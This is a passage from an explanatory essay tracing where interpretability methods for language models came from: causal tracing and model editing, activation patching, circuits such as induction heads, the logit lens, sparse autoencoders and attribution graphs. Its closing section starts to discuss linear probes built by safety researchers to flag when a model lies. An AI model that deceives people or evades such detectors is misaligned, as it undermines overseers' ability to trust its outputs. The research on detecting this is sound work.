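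In 7,500 tests, the edited GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the false statement than to the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the researchers rephrased the prompt. For prompts about similar subjects, it still assigned a higher probability to the correct answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best at layer 18, close to the peak of the causal traces.

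### Does a trace show where to edit?

Peter Hase and colleagues disputed the link between tracing and editing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that causal tracing did not show which layer was best to edit to replace a stored fact. In one variant of the editing task, success was related to the tracing results, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

An edit can work at a different place in the model from the one tracing identifies. Tracing shows which states carry information about the Space Needle to the output. An edit only has to introduce a strong enough signal for *Paris* somewhere along the way, even if the model recalls *Seattle* elsewhere.

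Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, edits should succeed even in layers with weaker traces, but a successful edit is then poor evidence that the fact was stored in that layer. This objection does not affect the measured indirect effects.

### What causal tracing took from work on images

Meng and colleagues cite Pearl and Vig for their use of mediation analysis, and Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both the Vig and Meng papers. Both the citations and the shared author indicate that the measurement in causal tracing comes from NLP.

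The editing method owes more to computer vision. David Bau, who shares first authorship with Kevin Meng, had worked on image generators. (A different researcher, Anthony Bau, led the study of neurons in translation networks.) David Bau and others forced neurons in these generators on or off in a 2019 study, which Mueller and colleagues include in their history of causal interpretability. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), he and his co-authors inserted new key-value pairs into a generator's layers. Meng and colleagues adapted this idea to transformers, where the problem has the exact solution given above.

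Vision research therefore did contribute to causal work on language models, but not through the Distill project on InceptionV1. Bau's first study of image generators came out before *Zoom In*.

### From components to paths

Patching a component changes everything that depends on it, so the effect doesn't show which route the information took. In their 2021 work on small transformers, Elhage and colleagues wanted to measure one kind of route, in which a head passes on what an earlier head has copied. They ran the model several times on the same text:

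1. Save all attention patterns, and keep them fixed in the later runs.
2. Run the model without adding any head's output to the residual stream, but save those outputs.
3. Run it again and add the saved outputs in place of the new ones, which are saved in turn for the next run.

The outputs saved in step 2 contain nothing from other heads, so step 3 includes what each head contributes alone but not what heads pass to one another. Repeating step 3 with the newly saved outputs adds the contribution of pairs of heads. This reduced prediction error only slightly in a two-layer model, so Elhage and colleagues set such pairs aside.

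This algorithm copies activations between runs, as patching does. But every run uses the same text, so it can't measure how much of the effect of changing the input passes through a head. Elhage and colleagues present it as an ablation.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses path patching, which computes a head's output on a changed input and inserts it only along chosen paths, such as those that reach the model's final scores without passing through another head. Wang and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of Vig's mediation analysis. Pearl had already defined path-specific effects in 2001, and Meng and colleagues cite him on these effects when they block the feed-forward networks.

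Readers can confuse two uses of the term "direct effect". Pearl uses it for the part of a changed input's effect that bypasses the mediator, while Wang and colleagues use it for the part of a head's influence that reaches the output without going through other heads.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small chooses between two names to continue a text like *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*, where the right answer is *Mary*, the indirect object. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher score than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average difference between the scores was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name.

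The researchers replaced the names with three unrelated ones to get a contrasting sentence with the same grammar. They began at the output, looked for heads whose changed outputs reduced the model's preference for *Mary*, and then looked for heads that influenced those. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads in seven classes:

| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Word after the first *John* | Copy information about *John* to this position |
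| Duplicate-token | Second *John* | Attend to the first *John* and signal the repetition |
| Induction | Second *John* | Signal the repetition by attending to the word after the first *John* |
| S-inhibition | Last word | Turn the name movers' attention away from *John* |
| Name mover | Last word | Attend to *Mary* and copy it |
| Backup name mover | Last word | Copy *Mary* if the name movers are disabled |
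| Negative name mover | Last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

The name movers gave *Mary* an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers multiplied the hidden states of many names by each head's weights and converted the results into word scores. The original name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

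To find the S-inhibition heads, they patched only the paths into the name movers' queries, which determine where the name movers attend. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had the largest effects. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the signal from these heads depends mainly on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. It mostly steers the name movers away from that position, and to a lesser extent away from the name itself.

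The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but Wang and colleagues give the circuit's size as 1.1% because they count each head separately at every token position. They tested whether the circuit could perform the task as well as the full model, contained every part the model uses, and had no unnecessary parts. The circuit did much better than a simpler one but failed the hardest of these tests.

The account also leaves out the feed-forward networks. Removing any single one after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. Vig's method shares this weakness of single-component tests.

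### Where the versions differ

The table compares the main versions of the method.

| Study | Run that receives the patch | Source of the new value | What the patch replaces | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues, neurons | Original sentence | Sentence with *man* or *woman* | A neuron | Ratio of two probabilities |
| Vig and colleagues, heads | Original sentence | Sentence with the other pronoun | Attention weights | Ratio of two probabilities |
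| Geiger, Richardson and Potts | Any example | Any other example | A hidden state | Match with an algorithm |
| Meng and colleagues | Sentence with noise | Clean sentence | A hidden state or a layer's contribution | Probability of the right answer |
| Wang and colleagues | Original sentence | Sentence with random names | A head's output on chosen paths | Logit difference |

The direction of the patch matters most when components can replace each other. Suppose either of two heads is enough to make a model choose *are*. Copying one head's *keys* output into the *key* run has the full effect. Copying one head's *key* output into the *keys* run has none, because the other head still supplies the plural. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed. The first patch therefore tests whether a head is sufficient, and the second tests whether it is necessary.

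The metric can change the picture just as much. In the example with *key* and *keys*, copying the head's output into the *key* run has these effects, if the model chooses only between *is* and *are*:

| Metric | Effect of the patch | Total effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | 7 | 57% |
| Probability of *are* | 0.68 | 0.93 | 73% |
| Proportional change in $p(\textit{are})/p(\textit{is})$ | 53.6 | 1,096 | 5% |

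The model and the patch are the same in every row. The ratio grows exponentially with the logit difference, so it makes the head look negligible.

Probabilities have a different drawback. When the right answer already has a low probability, heads that work against it, such as the negative name movers, are easy to miss. If noise has reduced that probability to 0.25%, a head that raises the logit difference by 2 adds about 1.6 percentage points, but one that lowers it by 2 removes only about 0.2.

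The contrasting input determines what a patch can detect. Replacing *she* with *he* tests for gender and little else. Adding noise to *The Space Needle* removes all of the model's information about the subject, including that it is a building. Noise can also produce vectors unlike those of any real text, and the network may respond to them unusually.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found that the choice of metric and the way the input is corrupted could change conclusions about which components matter. They recommend replacing words rather than adding noise, and generally favour the logit difference as the metric. Meng and colleagues report that their results were robust to different noise settings, but that doesn't show whether using a matched sentence instead of noise would give the same results.

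The choice of what to replace also limits what patching can find. Vig and colleagues changed a head's attention weights and kept its value vectors, so they could detect changes in which tokens the head attends to. Elhage and colleagues instead fixed the attention patterns and changed the outputs. Wang and colleagues patched a head's whole output, which reflects both its attention weights and its value vectors, and then examined the queries separately.

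### Who gets the credit?

The early studies used other names for activation patching. Vig and colleagues wrote about interventions on mediators. Geiger, Richardson and Potts used the term "interchange interventions", and Meng and colleagues used "causal tracing". Wang and colleagues list "activation patching" among their techniques in November 2022, without a citation. It is unclear who coined the term, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability were evidently using it by then.

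Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Nanda, a co-author of Elhage's paper, credited activation patching to Meng's 2022 paper in a guide he wrote that year. He classified the method as mechanistic interpretability but Meng's paper as something else. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead give priority to Vig and colleagues and to Geiger, Richardson and Potts.

They also point out that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading on language models in 2021 or 2022. That is a likely reason for the error, since both earlier papers date from 2020. The variety of names probably contributed too, because a search for "activation patching" would not have led to either paper.

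Meng and colleagues, whose paper Nanda cites, name Vig's study as the precedent for their analysis, and Wang and colleagues name it as the basis of path patching. The misattribution therefore does not mean that the method was reinvented. On the tests of priority, acknowledgement and people, activation patching has a stronger claim to an origin in NLP than probing, which vision researchers proposed independently.

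### Automated searches and a benchmark

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Arthur Conmy, a co-author, then led *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which automates the search. Its algorithm, ACDC, starts with all the connections between a model's components and works backwards from the output. It replaces what each connection carries with the value from a contrasting input. If the output hardly changes, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

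Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a task in which GPT-2 small must give a number greater than another. Researchers had already found a circuit for this task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and the earlier work had also found all 68.

Testing every connection separately is slow in a large model. Attribution patching instead estimates the effects from a gradient:

$$m(x, z(x')) - m(x, z(x)) \approx (z(x') - z(x)) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial z}$$

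The network has to process each input only once and run one backward pass, which computes the gradients for all components together. The estimate is exact if the output responds linearly to the component. It can be badly wrong if a head's attention is almost entirely on one word, because the softmax is then nearly flat and the gradient close to zero, even though a real patch might have a large effect. Saphra and Wiegreffe note the irony that Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set his work on circuits apart from gradient-based methods, which the field has since adopted.

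The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), by Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger, Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues, compares such methods on four tasks and five models. In the part that tests how well methods find circuits, attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best. The faster approximations therefore do not appear to lose much accuracy.

Another part of the benchmark tests how well methods find where a model represents a variable of a hypothesised algorithm, as in Geiger's addition example. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns directions in a hidden state by training them to make interchange interventions succeed. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. David Bau and Belinkov also co-authored the benchmark, so it brings together people from mediation analysis, causal abstraction and causal tracing.

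### Patching only part of a hidden state

Distributed alignment search patches selected directions in the hidden state and leaves the rest unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, argues that this kind of patch can change the output by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use for the task.

A hidden state of two numbers is enough to show how. Suppose the first number is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. The second number is always 0 in ordinary text, but later layers would choose *are* if it were positive. The states are then $(1, 0)$ for *keys* and $(-1, 0)$ for *key*. Now copy only the part that lies along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from *keys* to *key*:

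$$(-1, 0) + \big[(2, 0) \cdot v\big]\, v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, so the model outputs *are*. The diagonal seems to carry the subject's number to the output, even though this hidden state doesn't affect the verb in ordinary runs. Copying the whole state reveals the problem, because it gives $(1, 0)$ and leaves the output unchanged.

The calculation still fits the formula for a natural indirect effect, with the position along the diagonal as the mediator, so Pearl's definition does not rule out this error. Patching a whole component at least inserts a value that the component actually takes, whereas the state $(0, 1)$ never occurs on ordinary text.

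Wu and colleagues object that Makelov's definition of an illusion would also rule out good explanations. The objection is reasonable, because a network may well spread a property over several directions while later layers use only some of them. A direction that captures the whole property would then contain a part that has no effect, just as the diagonal does. The diagonal is misleading because the part that does have an effect never varies without intervention.

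The benchmark does not settle this dispute, because it scores a direction by whether swaps along it produce the outputs the algorithm predicts, and the diagonal in the example would get a perfect score.

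## What did the first work on transformer circuits take from vision, and what from NLP?

Activation patching came from NLP, but the idea of looking for circuits in transformers came largely from research on image models. Lakretz and colleagues had, however, described a "neural circuit" in an LSTM in 2019. The closest link between the two fields is Chris Olah, who began the work that became the Distill project on InceptionV1 and later led the first comparable project on transformers.

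### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Most NLP studies started from a linguistic property and looked for it in a network, whereas Olah and colleagues started from the network itself. They wanted to study it as biologists study cells, and spent thousands of hours examining individual neurons and the weights between them. They made three claims, about features, the circuits that weights form between features, and universality, the recurrence of both in different networks. They defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, which is a weighted combination of neurons and often just a single neuron.

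Their main example is a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover every orientation. To check that these neurons detect curves, the researchers used feature visualisation, which generates images that activate a neuron as strongly as possible, and the resulting images showed curves. They also looked at the photographs that activated each neuron most, tested the neurons on artificial curves, and rotated images until one detector stopped responding and the next one started. They took several of these methods from visual neuroscience.

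The other tests rely on weights. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, in which a neuron looks at a small patch of the previous layer and the same weights apply everywhere in the image. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects a simple curve detector to a more sophisticated one in the next layer. The positive weights form a curve, so the later neuron activates when the earlier detector responds to short pieces of that curve at each point along it. Weights from detectors for the opposite orientation are negative. Researchers used this account to set all the weights for curve detection by hand, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) is a separate article on the subject.

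This is strong evidence for the first two claims in the case of curves. Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in four well-known image networks but had not systematically compared circuits across networks.

### Why the approach had to change

Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published their paper in December 2021. Of the six people who wrote *Zoom In*, only Olah also worked on this paper, but its contribution statement credits him with the basic ideas of the framework and the discovery of its main circuit. Three of his new co-authors, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, were among the OpenAI colleagues whom *Zoom In* thanks for their support.

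The researchers aimed to do for language models what the Distill project had done for InceptionV1, but they wrote that the approach had to be "significantly rethought". In a convolutional network, a weight always connects the same relative positions, such as a pixel and its left-hand neighbour. In a transformer, by contrast, the tokens that an attention head connects depend on the text as well as on the head's weights.

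The residual stream posed another problem because it has no privileged basis, meaning that the individual numbers in the vector have no special role. For example, if a hidden state is $(3, 1)$ and a later head reads it with the weights $(1, 0)$, the result is 3. If we rotate both by 90 degrees, the state becomes $(-1, 3)$, the weights become $(0, 1)$, and the result is still 3. Rotating everything that reads from or writes to the residual stream in the same way leaves the model's output unchanged, even though the first number changes from 3 to −1, so it makes little sense to ask what that number stands for.

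The neurons inside a feed-forward network do have a privileged basis, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero leaves $(3, 1)$ unchanged, but rotating that vector by 90 degrees gives $(-1, 3)$, which the function turns into $(0, 3)$. Bolukbasi and colleagues took their "neurons" from a hidden state in BERT instead, which may help to explain why they found clear patterns as often for random directions as for single neurons.

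### Reading weights from token to token

Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem by studying whole paths that start and end at tokens. They used small models without feed-forward networks and ignored normalisation. Let $t_i$ identify the token at position $i$, let $W_E$ turn tokens into vectors, and let $W_U$ turn the final vectors into scores for the next token. The scores of a model with one attention layer are then

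$$s_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j$$

The first term depends only on the current token and captures which words tend to follow it, such as *Obama* after *Barack*. The second adds the contribution of each head $h$, where $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ are its value and output matrices. Multiplying the matrices in each term gives a table with one row and one column per token. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the table, so its entries have a definite meaning. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each head's table has 2.5 billion entries.

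The attention weights depend on another product of matrices. Before scaling and the softmax, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$t_i^\top W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E\, t_j$$

Elhage and colleagues call this the query-key circuit because it determines where the head attends. The output-value circuit in the previous formula determines how the attended token affects the prediction.

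This separation explains some otherwise puzzling errors. One head may make both *keep … in mind* and *keep … at bay* more likely by attending from *in* or *at* back to *keep* and raising the scores of *mind* and *bay*. Which words it promotes depends on *keep*, not on whether the current word is *in* or *at*, so it also makes *keep … in bay* and *keep … at mind* more likely.

The method of interpreting weights by following what they connect comes from the Distill project, and Elhage and colleagues cite a Distill article for it. They also compare attention to convolution. A head that always attends to the previous token acts like the weight a convolutional network gives to a neighbouring position, and other heads act like more flexible versions of such a weight.

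Some of the concepts came from NLP. Elhage and colleagues call patterns like *keep … in mind* skip-trigrams, after the skip-grams in a classic paper on word embeddings. They also compare the first term of the formula to a 2014 result by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg, who showed that many word-embedding methods implicitly factorise a table of word statistics. Levy later worked with Clark on BERT's attention heads, and Goldberg worked with Linzen on agreement.

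The researchers expected to study feed-forward networks, the part of the transformer that most resembles an image network, by closely following the Distill project's approach to vision and working out what each neuron represents. They had little success at first because most neurons were hard to interpret, and they left feed-forward networks out of their main analysis, although these contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

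### How an induction head works

In models with two attention layers, Elhage and colleagues found heads that continue repeated text. If a token A came before B earlier in the text, and A occurs again, these induction heads predict B:

$$[A][B] \ldots [A] \rightarrow [B]$$

The opening of the first Harry Potter book, one of the researchers' test passages, contains *Mrs Dursley* more than once. If we treat *Dursley* as a single token, the model predicts it after a later *Mrs* as follows:

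1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from *Dursley* to the *Mrs* before it. It adds information about *Mrs* to the residual stream at *Dursley*.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query at the later *Mrs* and compares it with the keys of earlier positions. The key at *Dursley* now contains information about *Mrs*, so the two match.
3. The induction head attends to *Dursley* and copies it, which raises its score as the next token.

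Elhage and colleagues call the second step K-composition, because one head's output becomes part of another head's keys. If $x_j$ is the initial vector at position $j$ and $M$ is the previous-token head's output-value matrix, the residual stream at $j$ after the first layer is roughly $x_j + M x_{j-1}$. The score that the induction head gives to $j$ from position $i$ is then

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,(x_j + M x_{j-1}) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + x_i^\top W_{QK} M\, x_{j-1}$$

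where $W_{QK}$ stands for $W_Q^\top W_K$. The last term compares the current token with the one before position $j$. It is large when both are *Mrs*. A model with one layer has no such term, because its attention scores depend only on the two tokens being compared.

If the current token has not occurred earlier in the text, the induction head attends to the first token and does almost nothing. BERT's heads appear to use the separator token in a similar way.

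To test this account, the researchers gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, although knowledge of English could not have helped. The researchers also checked the weights. If a head copies tokens, its output-value matrix should raise the score of whichever token the head attends to, and matrices that do this tend to have positive eigenvalues. The same should hold for the matrix $W_{QK}M$, which has to match a token with itself. Both matrices had strongly positive eigenvalues in every induction head the researchers had found.

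They later found a bug in the software behind one diagram. The corrected diagram confirmed the role of the previous-token head but showed that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The circuit was somewhat more complicated than they had first reported.

### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Language models usually predict tokens better later in a text because they can use more of what came before. The follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, calls this in-context learning and measures it by comparing a model's average error at the 500th token with its average error at the 50th. The paper hypothesizes that induction heads account for most of this improvement, even in large models, and draws its evidence from 34 transformers.

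In models with at least two layers, most in-context learning appeared early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Before that, prediction error at the 50th and 500th positions differed by less than 0.15 nats, a unit of prediction error. Afterwards the difference was about 0.4 nats, so the model gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. Neither change happened in one-layer models.

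The models also began to make the errors one would expect from induction heads. In the Harry Potter passage, they became worse at predicting *Potter* at the first *Mrs Potter*, because every earlier *Mrs* had been followed by *Dursley*.

The same timing could be a coincidence or have a common cause, so the researchers altered the architecture to make induction easier. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key before it:

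$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$, and the function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. With this change, a single layer can do what normally takes two. One-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier.

The researchers also removed attention heads from small models one at a time, and found that induction heads appeared to account for nearly all in-context learning in models without feed-forward networks. They compared this procedure to knocking out a gene, but Voita and Michel had already removed attention heads from NLP models in 2019.

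The table gives the researchers' own ratings of their strongest evidence.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward networks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

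The researchers had no results from removing heads in large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, because the procedure would have taken a lot of computation. They also had only about 15 training snapshots of each large model, compared with 200 of each small one, so a coincidence in timing is weaker evidence. A plausible alternative, which the experiments on small models can't rule out, is that large models learn at this point in training to combine heads across layers in many ways, and that induction heads are only one result.

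The large models contained heads that go beyond literal copying. When a sentence was given in English, French and German, one head in the 40-layer model attended to the earlier word whose translation came next. Another head worked on lists that labelled pairs of words by category, so that a colour and an animal, for example, always had the label 2. About 65% of its attention went to earlier examples of the right type. Both heads also continued repeated sequences of random tokens. The researchers suggest that the same mechanism can match similar meanings as well as identical words, but they had only a few examples.

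The researchers could not read the algorithm from the weights of large models, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. A head qualifies if, in repeated random text, it attends to the token that followed the current one earlier and raises that token's score. This definition is closer to how Clark and Voita had classified heads than to the weight analysis of the 2021 paper. It can also group different mechanisms together. In GPT-2, the researchers saw signs of heads that find the position of the earlier *Mrs* and then attend to the next position, without using shifted keys.

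Outside researchers supported the basic finding. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and a similar public model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the attention weights of heads in two-layer models with simple rules. For the previous-token head, a rule of always attending to the previous token recovered 99% of the accuracy lost when the head was removed. For the induction head, a simple induction rule recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points, so the simple description of an induction head is good but incomplete.

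### What the papers credit to NLP

Elhage and colleagues write that they benefited from earlier papers on attention heads, and they trace this research to visualisations by Llion Jones, a co-author of the original transformer paper. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* lists work by Jones, Vig, Voita, Clark and Htut.

NLP researchers had already described half of the induction circuit. Both Voita and Clark had found heads that attend to the previous token, and by 2022 it was widely accepted that such heads form in many language models. Elhage and colleagues explained that these heads help the model find repeated text. This function is apparent only from their connection to the induction head, because their attention pattern alone looks simply positional.

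"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes its goal as the main difference from the NLP studies, since it aimed to explain a computation from beginning to end and not just describe attention patterns. It also used much smaller models than BERT.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also bears on the dispute in NLP over whether attention weights explain predictions. A head's attention pattern reliably shows where its information comes from when the head acts alone, but the pattern can be misleading when heads feed into one another, as it is for the previous-token head.

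Elhage and colleagues recommend the review of BERTology by Rogers and colleagues. They describe probing as probably the largest strand of BERTology, but say they did not pursue it because they had decided not to investigate the residual stream directly and preferred "mechanistic over top-down probing approaches". Probing is top-down because the researcher chooses a property, such as grammatical number, before looking at the network.

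These passages show that the researchers knew the NLP literature in 2021 and credited part of it. They took their unit of study, the attention head, and some knowledge of what heads do from that literature. They considered probing but set it aside. Their aim and their practice of reading weights came from the vision project.

Both papers thank Samuel Bowman, who had worked with Zhang on probing untrained networks and with Htut on BERT's heads. The first also thanks Peter Hase for detailed feedback. Neither man is an author of either paper, so the acknowledgments are evidence of contact but not of a transfer of methods.

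Causal mediation analysis does not appear among the influences on the first work on transformer circuits. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* cites Vig's 2019 paper on visualising attention, but not his 2020 study of mediation or the interchange interventions of Geiger, Richardson and Potts. Its causal experiments remove heads or change the architecture, and none copies an activation from one input to another. Later work, such as Wang's, brought that method to the study of transformer circuits.

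Part of the mathematics came from neither field. Elhage and colleagues say that most of their observations about transformers were not new. They call the most striking example a 2021 theoretical paper by Dong and colleagues, which divides a transformer into paths in the same way to study what attention networks can compute.

### The logit lens

In 2020, a writer known as nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in a post on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often discuss AI risk. A transformer normally applies the matrix $W_U$ only to its final hidden state. The logit lens applies it to the hidden states of earlier layers too:

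$$s^{(l)} = W_U\, x^{(l)}$$

The result is a score for every possible next token at layer $l$. If *Dursley* has a low score at layer 3 and the highest score at layer 8, the layers in between have presumably brought the model close to that prediction.

The logit lens is formally a linear probe whose weights are fixed to the model's unembedding matrix, $W_U$. Because the probe isn't trained, the objection that it may have learned the task itself does not apply. However, earlier layers may hold information in a form that $W_U$ can't decode. The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and others proposed in 2023, therefore trains a small linear correction for each layer, making it more reliable but also more like an ordinary probe.

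Elhage and colleagues credit the logit lens post and explain how their approach differs. Because the hidden state is a sum of contributions from many heads and neurons, they can apply $W_U$ to each contribution separately. Suppose the initial vector gives *Dursley* a score of 0.5, an induction head adds 3, and another head subtracts 1. After both heads, the logit lens shows only the total of 2.5, while the separate scores show that the induction head raised it. The logit lens is a method for language models and depends on the structure of the transformer, but it came from neither academic NLP nor the Distill project.

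### Where sparse autoencoders came from

The difficulty with feed-forward neurons had a precedent in InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called such neurons polysemantic and offered superposition as an explanation, in which a layer spreads a feature over neurons that mostly detect something else. For example, one layer has a neuron that detects cars by their windows above wheels, but the next layer has no pure car neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that this saves neurons, because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

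Two dimensions are enough to illustrate the idea. Place three features at equal angles:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

If only the first feature is present, the state is $f_1$, and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the right answer. If the first two features are present together, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features look half as strong as they are. The arrangement therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

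Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to be severe in the residual stream. A feed-forward network typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, 25 of these networks have written to the stream, so there are 100 neurons for every dimension. In a February 2023 note, Olah called the lack of progress on feed-forward networks their paper's biggest weakness. By then, researchers had studied superposition in small artificial models, and Lee Sharkey and others had published an interim report on how to extract features from superposition.

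A sparse autoencoder is a small network that attempts this. It turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of feature values $f$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs $x$ from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2 f + b_2$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

where the first part penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. Each column of $W_2$ is the direction of one feature.

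The principle predates both the Distill project and the NLP studies of BERT. In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field described patches of photographs as sums of a few elements from a learned set. This method became known as sparse coding. The learned elements resembled the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

NLP researchers applied sparse coding to word vectors well before anyone used it to interpret transformers. Faruqui and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, converted ordinary word vectors into longer ones with mostly zero entries, whose dimensions people found easier to interpret. Arora and colleagues, in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses* (2018), argued that the vector of an ambiguous word is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its senses:

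$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx a_1 v_{\text{clothing}} + a_2 v_{\text{drawn game}} + \ldots$$

In 2018, Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to recover a word's different senses from its vector. In the same year, *SPINE* used a sparse autoencoder to make word vectors more interpretable. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to BERT's hidden states.

Later researchers acknowledged some of these precedents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from Olah's group at Anthropic, names Arora's work as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that the group knew of. Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), cite Yun's study as one of the few earlier attempts to find sparse features in trained models, but credit Sharkey's interim report with motivating their own work. NLP researchers therefore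 used the method first, but the immediate reason for using it in 2023 was the superposition hypothesis in mechanistic interpretability.

The neuroscientist Olshausen had links to both the vision and the NLP work. He co-authored the closest NLP precedent, the study by Yun and colleagues, and Olah and colleagues thanked him in 2020 for his comments on *Zoom In*, which was part of the vision project.

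### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic, combines several of these ideas. It introduces attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on one particular prompt. Building a graph takes these steps:

1. Train a replacement for the model's feed-forward networks. It is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reproduces what these networks compute from their input instead of reconstructing the input itself.
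2. Run the model on a prompt and keep its attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. Add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the scores of the next token. With the attention patterns fixed, these contributions simply add up.
4. Remove the features and connections with little influence on the output.
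5. Change the important features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In a companion paper, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activated features for Texas before answering *Austin*. When they replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered *Sacramento*.

The parts of the method have different origins:

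| Part of the method | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Features connected into a circuit | The Distill project on InceptionV1 |
| Fixed attention patterns, with contributions added over paths | Elhage and colleagues |
| Sparse features in place of neurons | Sparse coding in neuroscience, then in NLP |
| Replacing an internal value to test a prediction | Causal studies in NLP, including those by Vig and by Geiger |

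The last row shows which work came earlier more than which work directly influenced transformer circuits research, because neuroscientists and researchers working on image generators had also tested networks by intervening on them.

Fixing the attention patterns leaves part of the computation unexplained. For an induction head, a graph of this kind can show that the model copied *Dursley* but not why the head attended there, which is the most interesting part of the circuit. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic extended the method by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. This works because an attention score is a product of the two sides, which also made attention heads unlike anything in InceptionV1.

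Researchers from the NLP tradition had meanwhile combined sparse features with mediation analysis. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Samuel Marks and colleagues including Belinkov, Mueller and David Bau, estimates the indirect effect of each sparse autoencoder feature and connects the most important ones into a circuit. One of its test cases is subject-verb agreement.

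## How did linguistic probes become tests for truthfulness and deception?

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work and explains only one behaviour at a time. But if one direction in a model's hidden states separates honest answers from lies, a simple classifier could flag the lies even if nobody knows how the model produces them. Around 2022, researchers interested in AI safety began building such classifiers. They usually used linear probes, and the idea that a direction can represent a concept came from earlier research on word vectors.

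### Concepts as directions

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that arithmetic on word vectors could solve analogies. Subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a point close to *queen*. Rearranged, this means

$$v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{queen}} \approx v_{\text{man}} - v_{\text{woman}}$$

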